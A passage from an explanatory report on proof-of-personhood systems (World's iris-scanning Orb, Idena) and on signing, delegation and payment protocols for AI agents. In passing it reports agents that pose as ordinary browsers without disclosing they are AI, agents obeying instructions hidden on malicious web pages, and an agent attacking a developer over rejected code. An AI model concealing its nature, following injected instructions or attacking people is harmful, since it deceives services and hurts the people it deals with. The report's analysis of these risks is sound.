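The Orb turns an iris image into an iris code, a long string of ones and zeros that describes the texture of the iris. Software compares two codes by calculating the share of positions at which they differ. WorldDAO explains that this share is about 0.5 for two random codes and 0 for identical ones, and two scans of the same eye fall much closer to 0.

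Whoever searches the iris codes has to hold them. In World's earlier design, the developer Tools for Humanity ran the search alone, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. This is risky because people can't replace their irises after a leak the way they can replace a password.

Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without any of them seeing the data. To see how this works for irises, write each position of a code as 1 or −1, and suppose the stored code is (1, −1, 1, 1):

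1. The Orb picks random numbers, say (5, 2, −3, 7), and sends them to organisation A.
2. It subtracts them from the code and sends the result, (−4, −3, 4, −6), to organisation B. Neither list reveals the code, but the two lists add up to it.
3. A newcomer arrives with the code (1, −1, −1, 1). Each organisation multiplies its list by this code, position by position, and adds up the products. A gets 13 and B gets −11.
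4. The two totals add up to 2, which is the number of positions that agree minus the number that differ. With four positions, three agree and one differs, so the codes differ in a quarter of their positions.

Real systems use codes with thousands of positions and do the arithmetic with remainders, so that each list on its own is completely random. In this simple version, both organisations see the newcomer's code. To hide it as well, they must multiply two numbers that neither can see, which takes extra steps and more messages. They can also arrange to learn only whether the codes match, not how similar they are.

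The protection disappears if the organisations pool their lists, so it depends on who they are and whether the same owner, court or intruder could obtain both lists. World hired the security firm Least Authority to examine its first version, which split the search between two computers. Least Authority's *MPC Protocol for Uniqueness Check* (2024) found clean code and no serious errors, but the review assumed that both parties would follow the rules. The design had no security proof, the computers exchanged queries without encryption, and World hadn't yet deployed the code. The auditors recommended a second audit once World had finished the next version. Their report therefore supports the approach but doesn't show that the system World runs today is secure.

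### World in 2026

World, which OpenAI CEO Sam Altman co-founded, is by far the largest attempt to issue one credential per person. Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV, AI agent management role with selfie biometrics* reports that, by the company's own count in April 2026, 18 million people with scanned irises had used their credentials 150 million times, an average of about eight times each. IPTF counts more than 25 million registrations, possibly because it includes people who never visited an Orb. Only about 1.1 million users are in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*.

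In April, World also released version 4.0 of World ID, which lets users replace their secret keys and involves several parties in calculating pseudonyms. Its lowest level of assurance requires a selfie, the middle one an official identity document, and the highest a visit to an Orb. Each service decides which level to accept. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), World made its app available in more than 150 countries in October, but the highest level still requires an Orb.

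The selfie level makes joining much easier, but it relies on a phone, the device that World's white paper once called unsuitable. A website that accepts "World ID" without specifying a level may get only an ordinary liveness check done on a phone.

World's partners include Tinder, DocuSign, Shopify, Okta and the investment firm VanEck. Its most relevant product for companies like Arup is World ID for Zoom, which became generally available to Zoom's business customers on 18 October 2026. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how the tool compares a participant's face in the image that the Orb captured and signed, a live selfie from the World app, and frames from the video call. If they match, a badge appears on the participant's video.

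A face swap would now have to get past the phone's face check as well as deceive people on the call. However, the badge stays active on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, which employers can extend to 30 days, and anyone who took over the account during that time would still have the badge. WorldDAO's *World ID* advises services to use face checks on phones only for "applications with lower stakes", because the company can't be sure that a user's phone is running the right software or receiving real camera images. World cited the fraud at Arup when advertising the Zoom product, but a badge doesn't establish that a participant has authority to order a payment.

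Commercial demand is uncertain. Torpey reports that World named no bank as a customer when it launched its tools for financial firms, and that two of the investment companies testing the Zoom product had bought World's cryptocurrency, WLD, either directly or through their cryptocurrency arms. Tools for Humanity told staff about layoffs in June.

### Orders against iris scanning

World recruited many of its users by giving them WLD in exchange for a scan, and regulators have objected to this in one country after another. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists bans or enforcement in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea. These are some of the most important orders:

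| Place | Order | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Stop scanning (May 2024) | – |
| Kenya | Delete the biometric data (May 2025) | The data has been deleted |
| Philippines | Stop processing personal data (September 2025) | The company said it would ask the regulator to reconsider |
| Colombia | Close permanently and delete the data (October 2025) | Final since June 2026 |
| Thailand | Stop scanning and delete 1.2 million people's data | The company paused scanning and planned to go to court |

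Kenya's High Court found that World had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency, according to Torpey. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, says the judge also barred further collection until World has properly assessed the risks to people's data. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called World's collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

GMA News' *NPC orders Tools for Humanity to stop operations over data privacy concerns* reports that the Philippine regulator objected to both the payments and the amount of data collected. In Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025), a local operator replies that World doesn't store, sell or buy biometric data, and the company warns that the order could deny millions of Filipinos protection from fraud.

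Colombia's regulator addressed World's technical defence most directly. Nearly two million people had registered there, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that the regulator accepted encryption and splitting data into fragments as legitimate safeguards, but ruled that the data isn't anonymous if the system can still single out an individual. Any system that searches for duplicates has to single people out, so multi-party computation can make a leak less likely, but it doesn't exempt the system from data protection law.

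Thailand's regulator went further. According to Brickinfo TV, it concluded that World was identifying individuals, because nobody could be scanned twice. World had told people that it only wanted to verify that they were human. It could correct this by explaining the search clearly when it asks for consent, but it couldn't stop searching without giving up the limit of one credential per person. A criminal investigation is also under way. The Department of Special Investigation's *MOJ, MDES, and DSI updated on the case of World Coin* (2026) says most participants came for the cryptocurrency and misunderstood, or didn't know about, the consent they had to give.

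Deletion orders also create a problem for websites in other countries. Once World deletes somebody's iris code, it can't recognise that person at another Orb. Unless World also cancels the old credential, the person could enrol again and hold two.

### How Idena's users became puppets

Idena, a blockchain project launched in August 2019, is the best-documented case of credentials leaving their owners' control. It required no documents or biometrics. Everyone who wanted an identity had to solve six picture puzzles during the same two minutes worldwide, and repeat this every one to three weeks. Software couldn't yet solve the puzzles, and hardly anyone could complete two sets in time. Each verified person received an equal share of the rewards in Idena's own cryptocurrency.

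*The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that the puzzles worked but the limit of one account per person failed. Organisers recruited real people to solve the puzzles, held the secret keys to their accounts and collected the rewards. By May 2022, 23 organisers controlled at least 40% of all accounts and almost half the rewards, and three of these organisers controlled 19% of the accounts. The reward was only $2 to $14 per account for about 30 minutes of work each round, but that was enough to pay market wages in Russia or Indonesia.

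To deter sales, Idena locked 20% of each account's rewards, which the owner could withdraw only by destroying the identity. A seller who still knew the key could destroy the identity and take the money right after the sale, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers. Organisers avoided this problem by paying people a little each round, which gave them a reason to return.

The 40% figure is partly inferred. The researchers could see that the organisers had access to the keys, but some participants might have handed them over knowingly to save themselves trouble. The researchers think this is unlikely because they found no advertising for such a service and no complaints or lawsuits from customers. The lack of complaints is weak evidence, since people who earn a few dollars may not bother to complain. Two of the largest organisers, with about 14% of the accounts, provided stronger evidence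 when they confirmed that they paid people to take part. Some of the photographs these organisers shared showed children. Nikulin founded Idena, and both he and Berman own its currency, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failure.

A credential that only opens a forum account is worth less than one that produces regular payments, so fewer people would be recruited to hold one. The incentive to recruit holders grows with every service that requires the credential. Ohlhaver and colleagues also mention allegations that people have sold World ID accounts, so iris scans haven't removed the problem.

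An operator can also hire a person just for the check. An agent fills in the forms, the person appears for the face scan, and the agent carries on. The people Persona found who had sold video selfies provided a recorded version of this service. Neither liveness detection nor a personhood credential can expose a helper like this, because a real person is present.

### What a fake account costs

Most websites still limit accounts by requiring a phone number. They text a code to the number, but a large market sells access to numbers that can receive one. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* draws on prices tracked for more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average code cost $4.93 for Japan, $3.24 for Australia, $0.26 for the United States, $0.10 for Britain and $0.08 for Russia.

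Prices also differ by platform. Codes cost an average of $0.08 worldwide for Meta, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $1.02 for WhatsApp. When the team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's codes worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%, mainly because platforms can recognise many virtual numbers. Unless the first supplier refunds failures, its customers pay almost five times the advertised price for each working account.

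The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Stricter enrolment can therefore make fake accounts dearer even when it doesn't stop them. A personhood credential should have a similar but larger effect, as a comparison with Idena suggests:

| What the buyer pays for | Cost of 1,000 accounts |
|---|---|
| Text message codes, Britain | $100 |
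| Text message codes, United States | $260 |
| Text message codes, Japan | $4,930 |
| People, at Idena's full rewards | $2,000 to $14,000 every one to three weeks |

The last row is a rough guide, since organisers kept part of the rewards and wages vary by country. A single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms for many fake people, but a thousand accounts with personhood credentials require a thousand real people. Paying $14 for each helper may deter someone who wants to post 1,000 fake reviews, but a fraudster who expects to make $300 from each bank account can easily afford it.

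Demand can also raise prices. Before 61 national elections, the price of codes for Telegram rose by an average of 12% and the price of those for WhatsApp by 15%. If the same happened with personhood credentials, people would be most tempted to rent theirs out when websites most needed to count people correctly.

### Keeping a credential with its holder

Issuers and services can make a credential less useful to anybody other than its holder, usually at some cost to the holder's privacy or convenience:

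| Measure | What it makes harder | What it costs the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what one credential can do | Mass use of bought or rented credentials | The service has to count everything the holder does there |
| A face check on the phone | Use by a thief or buyer on their own | The phone has to store a signed image or template of the face |
| A return visit to a scanner | Sale and theft | Travel, another scan and possibly a record of the visit |
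| Revocation | Use of stolen credentials, or of fakes from a compromised scanner | The issuer needs a way to find the right credential |
| Expiry | Long-term use after a sale | Regular re-enrolment |

Repeating the face check works well against a thief, who doesn't have the victim's cooperation, but much less well against rental, because an organiser can pay the account's owner to take each check. Idena's rewards gave people the equivalent of $4 to $28 an hour. At that rate, a 30-second check would cost the organiser 3 to 23 cents, and one check a day would add $1 to $7 a month for each account. If a check remained valid for 30 days, as employers can choose for Zoom, the added cost would be only 3 to 23 cents a month.

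World's strongest defence against the sale of a World ID is that the seller can undo it. WorldDAO describes a procedure in which people who have lost a World ID return to an Orb and get a new one without a password. A seller could use this procedure to cancel the buyer's credential, much as an Idena seller could withdraw the locked rewards. As in Idena, this doesn't stop an organiser who regularly pays sellers not to cancel.

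Recovery creates another problem because a new secret produces new pseudonyms. WorldDAO acknowledges that this limits uses that need a lasting pseudonym, such as reputations or one-per-person payments. Signing the old secret again, as happens at an annual renewal, would keep forum bans in force, but a thief who had copied the secret could keep using it. Allowing one replacement a year would be a reasonable compromise, though it would leave some victims of theft waiting and let some banned users return.

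Credentials are easiest to revoke in groups. If someone compromises an Orb, the World Foundation can add every World ID linked to it to a list of credentials that services refuse. The system therefore has to record which Orb issued each credential. If a website could see which Orb issued a holder's credential, it could narrow the holder down from 18 million people to those who had used the same Orb, perhaps a few thousand in one city. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid this by showing only that the credential isn't on the list.

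None of these measures protects someone forced to cooperate by an abusive partner, an employer or a trafficker. The victim's face passes every check, and the abuser can take the victim to an Orb. A service could at least delay important changes and let victims report coercion privately, but it would need staff to respond to those reports.

### Exclusion, speech and the power of issuers

A website that demanded World's highest level of proof today would shut out more than 99% of humanity. According to Axios, the company plans to put an Orb within five to ten minutes of most people in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles, but that won't help people who live far from one. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* notes that eye disorders may also reduce the accuracy of iris recognition. World offers documents and selfies as alternatives. These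 let in many more people but are easier for attackers to exploit, and a service that trusts them less may treat those who rely on them as second-class users.

Wrongful refusal, in which the system mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled, is a harder form of exclusion to fix. A 1% refusal rate among a billion people would leave ten million without a credential, and they could not try again with different irises. To settle an appeal, staff would need to compare the newcomer's images with those of the user whose irises supposedly matched. To protect privacy, World deletes the images from the Orb and leaves the only copy on each user's phone, so staff could lack the evidence that the refused person needs. Requiring both eyes to match makes such cases rare, which may be the best available answer to the problem.

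Critics also worry that people may avoid controversial subjects if they need an official credential to post, even when the website can't see their names. Supporters can reply that unlinkable pseudonyms reveal less than the phone numbers many websites already demand, and that a forum can accept unverified users too. The pseudonyms protect people only if the cryptography works and the holder's secret stays safe. Accepting unverified users helps only while the credential remains optional, which is doubtful at work. World offers to install Orbs in its clients' offices, and an employee may find it as hard to refuse a manager as a poor person does to refuse money. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity says people can check from the published code that nobody at World receives their photos. That addresses what happens to the data, but it doesn't make it easier for an employee to refuse.

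The last objection concerns the issuer's power. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* argues that the founders want to "form the base of future democracy and social welfare". A company in that position could decide who counts as a person online. Tools for Humanity designed the Orb and originally ran the search for duplicates, and the World Foundation can revoke credentials or make them expire. WorldDAO replies that several parties could eventually run the search, or that anyone could if researchers find a safe way to publish protected iris codes. It calls that research the most difficult step.

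Accepting several issuers, as Buterin suggests, would limit this power sooner. It would also help people whose issuer has to leave their country. WorldDAO says users who lose a World ID through a mistaken revocation can get a new one at any other Orb, but now that the order against World is final, people in Colombia would have to go abroad to do so.

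## Signatures and delegation for AI agents

A personhood credential lets people prove that they are human, but when a customer sends an AI agent to a shop, the shop wants to know which agent has arrived, whom it works for and what that person has allowed it to do. If the agent is honest, the shop doesn't have to guess from pointer movements or scrolling. It can ask for a cryptographic signature that identifies the agent, and for a delegation, which is a verifiable grant of limited authority from a person to an agent.

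### How Web Bot Auth works

Agents have traditionally identified themselves with a line of text called the User-Agent, which any program can copy, or by their network address, which a cloud company may rent to somebody else next month. Web Bot Auth adds a signature. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is developing the protocol. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the group's September draft, describe a procedure with four main steps:

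1. The agent's operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it publishes at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and names the address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, unless it already has a copy, and checks the signature.
4. The website applies its own policy to that address, for instance by admitting the agent, slowing it down or blocking it.

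The draft includes a sample request to read one page. These are its parts:

| Field | Value in the sample | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| GET | A path on the website | The page the agent wants to read |
| Host | The website's name | Where the request is going |
| Signature | abc== | The signature itself, shortened for the example |
| Signature-Input | "@authority" and "signature-agent" | The signature covers the website's name and the signer's address |
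| created | 1700000000 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| expires | 1700011111 | The signature lapses 11,111 seconds later, or after about three hours |
| keyid | ba3e64== | A hash of the public key, so the website can pick the right key from a list |
| tag | web-bot-auth | The signature's purpose |
| Signature-Agent | The signer's web address | Where the website can find the public key |

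The agent chooses what to write in the last field, so the address is unverified until the website finds a key there that matches the signature. The website also has to check the address and the key as a pair. If it looked up the key alone, an agent could sign with its own key, name a well-known company's address and pass as that company.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. A fraudster can publish such a key as easily as a legitimate business can. According to Meunier and Major, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request.

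*Proof-of-Agentness* points out that an ordinary script can sign with the same key as an AI agent, so a signature is not evidence of AI. A website that wants to reserve a service for agents run by language models needs another test.

The signature is designed not to identify the user. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or role, because websites could use a personal key to track its owner. A bank that receives a signed request to open an account may therefore know which company's agent sent it, but not on whose behalf.

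### Replay, key changes and abandoned addresses

The sample signature covers the website's name but not the page, the type of request or any data the agent submits, such as an order form. Anyone who obtained a copy could reuse it for other requests to the same website until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and encourage agents to sign the page and the type of request as well. To protect an order form, the agent also has to add and sign a hash of its contents. They left this step optional because most automated requests only read pages.

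A website can also require a new random number in each signature and refuse any number it has seen before. This is harder for a website with many servers, because two copies of a request could reach different servers at the same moment. The servers would accept both unless they shared one record of used numbers and updated it before accepting either copy.

Operators should change their keys from time to time. They publish the new key beside the old one, switch to it, and later remove the old one. Websites recognise the agent by its address, so it keeps its reputation when the key changes.

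A stolen key is a more serious problem, because the protocol gives the operator no way to warn websites. The operator can only remove the key from its published list and wait for each website to fetch the list again. In one of the draft's examples, websites may keep their copy for 24 hours, so a thief could keep signing new requests for up to a day. The operator also has to keep the list online, because a website that can't reach it must keep the old copy, which still includes the stolen key. This rule is needed because a brief outage at the operator could otherwise disable its agents everywhere.

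An operator can abandon an address with a bad reputation and start again at another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. Blocking an address is a real penalty only for an operator that has built a good reputation there.

An honest operator can also lose its address by letting the domain name lapse. Whoever registers the name next can publish new keys and use them to make valid signatures. A website that trusts an address because of its history should therefore check now and then that the same operator still owns it.

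### Who signs so far

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covered 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. For 21 of the agents, it found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves as something like an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

Google now signs some requests from its Google-Agent. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* advises websites to keep checking network addresses as well, because many genuine requests still arrive without a signature. It also suggests that a website that needs to respond quickly can answer first, check the signature afterwards and penalise the sender's later requests if the check fails. This may be acceptable for serving a news article but not for making a bank transfer.

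Website owners can have a company that filters their traffic check signatures for them. Akamai does this and lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block the agents it recognises. Cloudflare announced Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and added a category called "signed agents" that August. According to Lee, in *The age of agents*, an agent qualifies if end users generally direct it, the platform it runs on signs its requests and it follows Cloudflare's policy. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

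Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out remote browsers that other people's agents use, so their signatures identify the platform but not the customer. If one customer is testing stolen credit cards while a thousand others are buying groceries, a website that relies on the signature has to block all of them or none.

In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a partial remedy called the Hashed User ID. It lets a website act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). To protect users, the ID would have to be different on each website, like the pseudonyms that a personhood credential produces.

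### Tokens that carry a person's permission

Web Bot Auth doesn't deal with delegation, even when several parties sign. In one of Meunier and Major's examples, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The website can tell that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed, but not whether the agent authorised the browser to act for it, or what Alice wanted.

People already delegate limited authority to ordinary software. When someone lets a calendar app read their airline bookings, the airline gives the app a token, a piece of data that grants limited access, so the app never needs the password. OAuth 2.0 is the standard for this. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, lets an identity provider tell other services who the user is.

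South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending both standards to agents. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there and then issues it a delegation. The agent can present three tokens:

| Token | What it contains |
|---|---|
| User ID token | The identity provider's signed statement about the person |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its abilities and limitations |
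| Delegation token | References to the other two tokens, the permitted acts, an expiry time and a place to check for withdrawal, all signed by the person |

The references, which can be hashes, tie the permission to one person and one agent. Another agent couldn't use a copied delegation token, as long as the service makes every agent prove that it holds its own key.

Listing an agent's limitations can matter as much as listing its permissions. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's own credentials. The agent reads only text, so it skips a specialist's video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning that some information went unused. If the agent had used a token that listed this limitation, the portal could have prompted a person to review the video.

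Users can write permissions most easily in ordinary language, but permissions are easiest to enforce in a fixed format. "Don't open private emails" leaves the agent to decide which emails are private, and a malicious message might persuade it to decide wrongly. A rule that blocks a particular folder works regardless of what the agent decides. South and colleagues therefore suggest that a language model translate the user's sentence into fixed rules, which the user reads and corrects before signing. The agent can also ask for approval before doing anything unusual or risky, but users who get too many requests tend to approve them without reading.

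### An allowance of $200

Suppose Lena tells her agent to buy running shoes from one particular shop today and to spend no more than $200. A delegation token for this might contain the following:

| Part of the token | Value | What the shop checks |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Hash of Lena's ID token | Her identity provider vouches for her |
| Agent | Hash of the agent's ID token | The agent holds the matching key |
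| Place | This shop only | The token names this shop |
| Permitted act | Single purchases, no subscriptions | The order is a single purchase |
| Limit | $200 in total, including tax and delivery | This order and earlier ones add up to $200 or less |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight in Lena's time zone | The time hasn't passed |
| Withdrawal | An address to consult | Lena hasn't cancelled the permission |
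| Signature | Lena's | Nobody has altered the token |

Lena didn't specify all of this in her sentence. She didn't mention delivery, and when "today" ends depends on the time zone. A $19 monthly membership would fit easily within today's limit but would cost her $228 over a year. By reading the translated rules before signing, she can notice such gaps.

At 11 a.m. the agent orders shoes for $140, which leaves $60. If it then tries to buy a jacket for $75, the shop refuses, and another shop would refuse the token. But if two orders for $140 arrive at the same moment, a careless shop could compare each with the full $200 and accept both. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that avoids this by reserving the money before it issues a credential for a single purchase. If Lena had allowed purchases at any shop, no shop would know what the others had sold her, and a bank or payment network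 would have to track the total.

Lena's agent might also pass part of the job to other agents. Some credentials use cryptography to prevent anyone from passing on more authority than they received. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews this method, called "attenuation". Attenuation alone can't protect a budget, because Lena's agent could give two helpers $150 each. Each amount is within the agent's own limit, but the combined $300 exceeds it. The helpers also need a shared spending limit.

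The token limits the damage to $200 at one shop, but the agent could still buy the wrong size or follow instructions on a malicious page to choose the most expensive pair. If Lena had given the agent her card number and told it to stay under $200, the limit would have depended on the agent following her instruction.

### Payment protocols

Payment and technology companies are building similar checks into online checkouts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. In a press release from Cloudflare (2025), Visa's Jack Forestell said that merchants shouldn't have to choose between "blocking bots and serving real customers". Recognising an agent helps with this, but the merchant also needs evidence that the customer agreed to the purchase.

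Google's Agent Payments Protocol deals with this agreement by recording the user's authorisation as a signed "mandate" that contains a hash of the transaction, according to *Provable Authority*. If somebody swapped Lena's $140 shoes for a $190 jacket, the hash would no longer match. The protocol also returns a receipt and ties the mandate to a key, so a thief with only a copy of the mandate couldn't use it. A third system, the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises the checkout itself.

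A mandate for one exact basket of goods is stronger evidence of consent than a $200 allowance, but the customer has to review the basket and sign before the agent can pay. With an allowance, the agent can pay while the customer is away. A sensible bank might accept allowances for small purchases and require a signature on the exact transaction for large ones.

A signed mandate can still be used more than once. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues, who added checks to Google's protocol because someone could reuse a mandate or use it in the wrong context when many requests arrived at once. Their version accepts each mandate only once.

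US guidance on identifying and authorising AI agents is at an early stage. NIST has error limits for selfie checks, but no finished guideline that a bank could use for accepting a customer's agent. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed in October as the second post in a series. NIST also plans a project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control what they do, and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments.

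### AgentKit and the person behind an agent

A delegation token doesn't stop one person from sending a thousand agents, each with its own valid permission. World's AgentKit, released in March 2026 and extended in June, addresses this by building on World ID to let an agent prove that it acts for a unique human. If a website can recognise when several agents belong to the same human, it can set its limits per person. A ticket shop could then sell Lena four tickets in total, whether she sends one agent or fifty.

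The proof connects the agent to a person but not to an instruction. If Lena's agent misread her request and ordered a $900 bicycle, the proof would be just as valid as it was for the shoes. The shop would need her signature on the purchase, or an allowance that covered it, to know that she had agreed.

AgentKit also has the weaknesses of World ID, the credential it relies on. An organiser like those at Idena could pay 50 people to link their World IDs to 50 agents, and every proof would be valid even though none of those people made the agents' decisions. Because World ID hides its holder's identity, a shop could refuse further orders from the same person but couldn't phone them to ask whether an order was genuine.

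A company offering concert tickets or free trials may only need to count people. But a bank that receives an order to move money needs to know which customer gave it and what that customer approved, so AgentKit could at most supplement a delegation there.

### A verified human at the head of the chain

When one agent delegates to another, the permissions form a chain. A website that traces the chain back usually finds an account or a key, which someone other than its owner may control. *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes attaching a verified person to the start of the chain. The document, dated August 2026, is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not endorsed it.

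When a person issues the first delegation, an approved issuer performs a biometric check and signs an attestation that an identified, living person was present. The attestation holds a reference to the person's identity credential, the time and assurance level of the check, a random number that ties it to this delegation alone, and an address where anyone can check whether it is still valid. It contains no face or fingerprint data. Every later delegation in the chain has to keep a link to the attestation. A service that receives a request must follow that link and refuse the request if the attestation is missing, out of date or withdrawn.

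The service doesn't learn the person's name, but an authorised investigator could find it out later under whatever disclosure rules apply. Withdrawing the attestation would cancel every permission based on it, even if the individual keys were still valid. This could help someone who had lost track of which agents were acting for them.

Zagarella also allows several people, such as two out of three directors, to approve a delegation together. The draft requires a separate capture process for each person. If each biometric check let through 2% of attacks and the checks failed independently, an attacker would get past two of them only once in 2,500 attempts. But the same face-swap tool could defeat both checks despite the separate captures, and the second check would then add much less protection.

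The draft leaves the quality of the biometric check to the issuer, so all the weaknesses of liveness detection remain. It also measures freshness from the check to when the person issues the delegation, not to when the agent acts. An agent could present a chain that began eleven months ago, and the attestation would still pass as fresh if the person had scanned their face just before issuing the delegation. A short expiry date on the delegation would fix this, but people would have to scan their faces more often.

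### Agents that don't sign

Dishonest operators can leave out the signature. Wang and colleagues note that not all browsing agents identify themselves, which makes a voluntary system ineffective against those that don't. A website also can't treat a missing signature as a warning. Meunier and Major stress that it gives no information about the sender, since most web requests are unsigned, including those from people using ordinary browsers.

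Supporters reply that websites can reward agents that sign. In slides for the IETF working group, one presenter argued that agents will need special treatment to succeed, because security systems treat automation as a sign of abuse and agents are "guilty by association". A website could let signed agents skip the puzzles and give them higher limits, while unsigned visitors face the usual behavioural checks. Operators would then have a commercial reason to sign, and to behave well enough to keep the privilege.

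The earlier example of a million sign-ups shows who would benefit. Suppose that 9,000 of its 10,000 agents are honest, and that the detector again catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people:

| Visitors flagged | No agents sign | All honest agents sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest agents | 950 | 950 |
| Honest agents | 8,550 | 0 |
| People | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Share of flags that are dishonest agents | 3.2% | 4.6% |

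Signing spares 8,550 honest agents an unnecessary check and cuts flags by 29%. It catches no additional dishonest agents and doesn't help the 19,800 people. If the website became stricter with everyone without a signature, it would hurt those people most, because their browsers don't sign.

A protocol called PACT could extend the favoured route to people. The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that Cloudflare announced it in June 2026 with the makers of those browsers. PACT would give welcome visitors, human or agent, a token that websites can't use to track them. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes a warning about anonymous proofs in general, that "what gets proven can expand" once the infrastructure exists. For example, a website might first ask for evidence of past good behaviour and later require an account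 with a particular company.

Dishonest operators can also sign their requests, behave well until websites trust them and then misuse that trust. In October 2026, Cloudflare began continuously evaluating the bots it had verified, for example by checking whether they slow down when a website tells them to. It did so because, according to its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), identity alone doesn't guarantee responsible behaviour. Such monitoring catches a crawler that overloads a server, but is less likely to catch an agent that places one well-formed order with a stolen card.

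### The power of a few intermediaries

Anyone can publish a key, and any website can check a signature without asking a third party. Meunier and Major designed the protocol so that agents and websites need no prior relationship. But a small website can't research thousands of unfamiliar addresses, so it will tend to rely on someone else's list. Whoever maintains a widely used list can decide which agents can work on much of the web.

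Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticizes Cloudflare's list as gatekeeping, though it accepts that the list is also quality control for paying customers. To get on it, operators have to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum amount of traffic, and Cloudflare removes entries whose traffic drops off. The traffic requirement is particularly hard on new agents, which may need to be on the list before enough websites will admit them to reach that minimum.

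Cloudflare also has interests on several sides. One of its engineers co-wrote the IETF draft. The company filters traffic for websites and decides which agents to recognise, which include its own remote browser. In August 2026 it began offering agents identities, as permanent web addresses, and digital wallets they can spend from, according to Fortune (2026). In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposed further work on identifying the user behind an agent. Rijo reports that a coalition will take this work to standards bodies, but that Cloudflare hasn't named the members. A shop could end up with one supplier that vouches for the agent, holds the customer's money and decides whether to let the agent into the shop's site.

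Cloudflare has good reasons for taking on some of these roles. A company that sees traffic to many websites can spot an abusive agent sooner than any single site can, and its customers can still set their own rules. Akamai offers an alternative, and Google publishes its keys for anyone to use. The danger is greatest where websites accept a supplier's default settings without review, because a small agent operator can then appeal only to the supplier.

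Delegation could create new gatekeepers. With OpenID Connect, services generally rely on a central identity provider to confirm tokens, so the provider may learn which services each customer's agent uses. South and colleagues suggest credentials with selective disclosure, which the agent can show directly to a service. These reduce central record-keeping, but developers would have to rebuild OpenID Connect's existing tools for renewing and withdrawing permissions.

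Separating the lists from the companies that filter traffic would reduce the risk. The IETF draft allows lists that contain only agents' addresses, from which websites fetch the keys themselves. Several organisations could publish such lists, and a website could combine or switch between them. Published criteria and a way to appeal against removal would also help, as would a trial period with low limits for agents that don't yet have much traffic.

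People who run an agent on their own computer would still be at a disadvantage. They could publish a personal key, which websites might use to track them, or send the agent through a platform that is already on the list. The Cloudflare paper deals mainly with company-hosted agents and treats local agents separately. If websites come to favour signed traffic before anyone solves this, people who run agents privately will face more puzzles, refusals or both.

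## Who answers for what an agent does

A shop can tell from a signature that an AI agent has arrived and which company's key it carries. But the signature doesn't determine who pays if the agent orders the wrong goods or sends money to a fraudster. Scott Shambaugh knew that an agent had attacked him over the rejected matplotlib code, but he couldn't hold its hidden operator to account.

At least five parties might have to answer for an agent: the user who sent it, the developer who built it, the operator who runs it, the issuer who vouched for the user, and the service that let it in. Suppose Lena's agent pays $900 to a shop that never delivers. The payment looks the same from outside in each of these cases:

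| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Lena approved the purchase without reading it | Lena |
| The agent obeyed instructions hidden on a web page | The developer |
| A thief used the operator's signing key | The operator |
| A fraudster had enrolled under Lena's name | The credential issuer |
| Lena's bank accepted a permission that had expired | The bank |

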